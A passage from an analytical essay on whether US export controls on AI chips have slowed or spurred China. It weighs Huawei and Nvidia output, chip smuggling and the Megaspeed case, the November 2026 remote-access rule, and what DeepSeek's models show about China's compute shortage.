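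Chinese toolmakers offer a rough test, because Chinese factories were already buying from them before 2022. Naura, the largest, had revenue of about 6 billion yuan in 2020, 15 billion in 2022 and 30 billion in 2024. Its revenue grew about 2.4-fold in the two years that ended just after the October 2022 rules arrived, and doubled in the next two. If the rules had transformed its prospects, we might expect growth to have sped up, but it slowed slightly. The test isn't conclusive, because large companies tend to grow more slowly than small ones, and the earlier sanctions on Huawei and SMIC may already have scared customers into buying Chinese. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, relays a report that instead finds Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions.

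Naura also started from a low base, because Chinese toolmakers in 2023 could supply very few of the types of advanced equipment used in a 7nm factory. It can grow quickly by selling machines for older processes while SMIC still depends on imported machines for its most advanced process.

The argument that the controls backfired is much stronger for AI chips. After eight years of subsidies, from 2014 to 2022, Nvidia still had almost the whole Chinese market by Huang's account, and its share collapsed only after the controls. The AI boom that began in late 2022 raised demand for every AI chip, but by itself it didn't give buyers a reason to switch from Nvidia to Huawei. The controls probably explain most of the early switching by private companies, with Beijing's purchasing rules becoming the main cause later.

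US restrictions also cut Huawei off from TSMC, which made its first Ascend chip until 2020. With free access to TSMC, Huawei would probably be selling better AI chips today, but China would be less self-sufficient because the chips would be made in Taiwan. The controls have therefore probably increased the share of AI chips that China makes for itself while lowering their quality. Premise 4 is that China will replace what the United States withholds sooner than it would under free trade. Chinese suppliers do seem to be replacing foreign ones sooner, but it is doubtful that their chips are as good.

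### Whether faster growth closes the gap

The Council on Foreign Relations compared the published product plans of Huawei and Nvidia, using the same kind of score as the October 2022 rules. It found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's two new chips for 2026, both versions of the Ascend 950, score lower than its existing Ascend 910C. Huawei doesn't plan to release a chip that beats Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of 2027. These scores may also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform, since researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

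Huawei's response is to make more chips. In the analysis's high scenario, which is generous to Huawei, the company produces 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, while Nvidia produces 4.5 million, 6.75 million and just over 10 million in the same years. The calculation below counts a 910C as one unit of compute and assumes every chip is its maker's best.

| | 2025 | 2027 |
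|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 0.8 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 10.1 million |
| Power of an Nvidia chip (910C = 1) | 5 | 17 |
| Huawei's compute | 0.8 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's compute | 22.5 million | 172 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | 3.6% | 2.3% |

Huawei falls further behind Nvidia even though its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia more than doubles its own output and Nvidia's best chip becomes more than three times as powerful. In the Council's full model, which allows for each company's mix of old and new chips, Huawei's total computing power is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the middle scenario, Huawei produces half as much, and its share is 1% by 2027.

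The essay openly argues for keeping the controls, so its assumptions are worth checking. Its middle scenario has Huawei making one million chips in 2026. IDC counted 572,000 shipped in the first half, which suggests about 1.1 million for the year, slightly above the middle scenario and well below the high one. Shipments are an imperfect measure of production, since some of these chips may contain older silicon that TSMC made.

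Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even counting chips made with stockpiled and smuggled memory. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, puts the figure below 1%, but it counts only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all its US competitors.

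SemiAnalysis is far more optimistic about Huawei's potential. It put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. (A die is a piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and each 910C contains two.) But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which the US restricted in 2024. Another SemiAnalysis estimate, which the Council cites, has Huawei producing up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but with only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. If Chinese manufacturers learn to make high-bandwidth memory in volume, the forecasts of 2% and 4% could soon look much too low.

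The strongest contrary estimate comes from Bernstein, which, according to Forkast, expects the Chinese-made share of China's AI chips to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and domestic capacity to exceed demand in 2028. Both this forecast and the Council's could be right, because Bernstein compares Chinese supply with Chinese demand, which is much smaller than American demand. By the Council's figures, US cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in 2025. Chinese factories could therefore meet all domestic demand and still produce a small fraction of what Nvidia does. If Bernstein's forecast comes true, it would prove Han right about self-sufficiency, but it wouldn't show that China had caught up.

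The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), dated 18 November, devotes a chapter to China's attempt to control AI technology "from wafer to weights", or from raw silicon to finished models. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, reports the commission's view that export controls are keeping China's military behind. A military with equally good domestic chips would have little reason to seek Nvidia's, so this supports the Council's view of chip quality. It has no bearing on whether Chinese suppliers would have grown more slowly without the controls.

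Rhodium Group has modelled possible combinations of policy choices and growth in China's chip industry. It compares the AI compute installed in the United States with all the AI compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

| US lead in compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
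| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium doesn't assume that strict controls make China's chip industry grow faster, but its figures can be used to work out what would follow if they did. Suppose strict controls always lead to fast growth and looser ones to slow growth, which is about as strong as the backfire claim could be. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, and the lead in 2027 would be much larger under strict controls. On these figures, the backfire would leave the United States no worse off by 2030. The harm would come later, when China would have a stronger chip industry than under looser controls and the United States would have less left to withhold.

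## Whether China gets the computing power it needs for AI

China's AI developers have never depended on Chinese chips alone, so Rhodium's figures include the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. The developers have also used Nvidia chips bought before the rules tightened, versions Nvidia redesigned to comply with the rules, and smuggled chips. If enough foreign computing power reaches them, the controls could fail to hold back China's AI even while its chipmakers stay far behind.

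### Redesigned chips and TSMC's dies

Nvidia based the H800 on the H100 but slowed the link between chips from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Developers train a large model by splitting the work among many chips that constantly exchange results, so a slower link leaves processors idle. Good programmers could recover much of the lost time. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. The October 2023 update to the export controls then stopped sales of the A800 and H800, which probably kept much of the remaining order from arriving.

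Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 on the US measure, about 15% of the H100's 15,824. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell roughly a million H20s in 2024, which would equal only about 150,000 H100s in raw processing power. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100 and runs trained models better than you would expect from its score.

Huawei also used shell companies to get more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying it, CSIS reported in March 2025. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for a million chips before packaging losses. If each chip has 60% of the performance of an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, a million would match 600,000 H100s. Huawei can't finish them all without enough high-bandwidth memory, but this may still be the largest breach of the controls so far. Some of Huawei's growth in AI chips therefore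 came from circumventing the controls rather than from Chinese manufacturing.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which added checks for foundries and packaging companies. The checks could not recover the dies Huawei already had.

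### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 chips were as powerful as an H100, they would have added about as much raw processing power as the million H20s that Nvidia was expected to sell there legally. That is a lot for China but little compared with the millions of AI chips Nvidia makes each year. The range is too wide to show how well the controls are enforced.

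Court cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four US federal cases since 2025 involving shell companies, false paperwork and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $300 million would buy 10,000 chips. If the median estimate is anywhere near right, prosecutors have traced only a small part of the trade. The buyers include blacklisted universities that Washington has specifically tried to cut off, as Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

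Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell chip smuggling from renting. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in the region, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Renting lets Chinese companies train models on chips in Malaysia without bringing the chips into China.

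Investigators suspect that some of the hardware entered China. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police were examining whether they then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. The US Justice Department is running a criminal investigation. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says two Chinese firms installed chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, newer than the H100, in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. That link alone doesn't show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

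The official findings are much narrower than the suspicions. Washington put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. It did not say in the rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny notes in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Tan reports in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026) that Malaysia's trade ministry denies having cleared the firm and is checking for illegal re-exports.

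The investigators have been slow. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Entity List decision came only in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, publicly criticised the department for the delay. The governments also cooperated poorly. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. Its ministry says it repeatedly asked US authorities for help in getting information from Supermicro, an American server maker, and received little. The two governments are now setting up a mechanism to help enforce the US controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

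This record supports the premise that Chinese firms open routes faster than officials close them. It's weaker evidence that officials can't close them at all, since Nvidia, the main supplier, cut off a customer that had been buying on a very large scale.

### The rules of November 2026

In May 2026, BIS confirmed that US rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a Chinese developer could rent chips owned by a Malaysian or Singaporean company and use them over the internet.

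The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this arrangement. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, on the measure that earlier rules apply to single chips. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading chips across several buildings.

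The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a customer's chip is unrestricted, which should reduce the chance of another case like that of the TSMC dies.

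BIS leaves Chinese companies some room. It will consider remote-access licences case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The same chips can choose videos for users or train a chatbot, so an inspector would have to know what software was running to tell whether the exemption applied. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster also calls some of the government's assertions about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable".

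In early December 2026 it was still too soon to measure the rule's effects. Washington restricted the sale of these chips to China in October 2022 but didn't restrict their rental on a similar scale until this rule, four years later. In January 2026 it also loosened the limits on direct sales by moving some chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Chinese developers have therefore never faced a complete embargo, so their results can't show what one would do.

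### What DeepSeek's models showed

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason through problems, in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

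According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s.

The engineering was still impressive. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and move between chips faster than the usual 16-bit ones. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15%, for communication to cope with the H800's slower link. An unrestricted chip would also have needed to use some of its capacity for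 communication.

John Villasenor wrote for the Brookings Institution in January 2025 that DeepSeek had shown the limits of the controls, which had given Chinese engineers a strong reason to use computing power more efficiently. Lennart Heim of RAND, a US research organisation, and CSIS replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips it could buy because of the gap in the 2022 rule. On this view, R1 was evidence about that gap, which Washington had closed in October 2023, and the effects of closing it would take time to appear.

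The reply is right about the hardware, because a cluster of 2,048 H800s has a combined score of about 32 million, so even one rented abroad would exceed the new threshold by a factor of 2.7. Villasenor's point about incentives is stronger, since scarcity probably did push DeepSeek to economise. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too, on many more chips.

DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have agreed that chips were the constraint. In a July 2024 interview he said that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power to match the best foreign results, because their model designs and use of data were less efficient. He gave the interview six months before R1 made his company famous, so he is unlikely to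 have been trying to influence the later debate about R1.

DeepSeek's later experience fits his complaint. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while using Ascend to run the model. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having been trained with less computing power than the leading American models. China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) mentions an allegation, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek used banned Blackwell chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. If the allegation is true, enforcement failed badly, but DeepSeek would have had little reason to take the risk if it had been content with Chinese chips.

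### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had reached each new level of capability an average of seven months after American ones since 2023, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the best American models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the result, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. Both comparisons cover only released models.

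Chinese developers are themselves pessimistic about computing power. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that a Chinese company had a 20% chance or less of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said American companies could devote enormous computing power to research on their next models, while serving existing customers used up most of what his own team had.

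Nvidia still dominates training, but developers find Chinese chips easier to use for running finished models, because they can divide that work among smaller groups of chips. Some training has also moved to Chinese chips. Zhipu, a Beijing company, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. That shows Huawei's Ascend chips can train useful models, but training an image generator is a much smaller job than training a leading language model.

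### Why a gap of a few months can hide a large shortage

If controls really starved China of compute, one might expect its models to be years behind. A rough calculation shows why they might not be. Epoch AI has found that developers increased the computing power used to train leading models by about four times a year, and that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Together these raise "effective" compute by about 4 × 2.8 = 11 times a year. If a follower grows at the same rate as the leader but always has less, then

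lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(11)

The table applies this to several of the American leads in Rhodium's projections.

| US lead in compute | Lag in models |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 months |
| 7 times | 10 months |
| 12 times | 12 months |
| 17 times | 14 months |

A lag of seven or eight months is therefore consistent with a roughly fivefold shortage. The calculation is crude because it assumes that both countries use the same share of their compute for training and have the same techniques. It also treats each country as a single developer, although a Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one model can do better than the national total suggests.

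The result means that people who share Han's view can't infer from a small gap that China has enough chips, but it also weakens the case for strict controls. In Rhodium's projections for 2027, strict controls raise the American lead from seven times to twelve, which in this calculation adds less than three months to China's lag. The controls would delay China much more if progress slowed. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, a fivefold lead would put China nearly eighteen months behind.

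Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which saves much of the computing power the stronger model's makers used to find out what works. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for strict controls, so its account deserves some caution. By its count, DeepSeek collected only about 150,000 of the exchanges, which seems too few to explain most of DeepSeek's progress. Copying helps a developer keep up with stronger models but is much less useful for getting ahead of them.

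Test scores also don't measure how many people can use a model. A few chips are enough to run a set of tests, but serving millions of customers, or running thousands of AI agents at once, takes far more. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end computing power severely limited the service it could offer on the larger version. It said it expected to cut that version's price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year.
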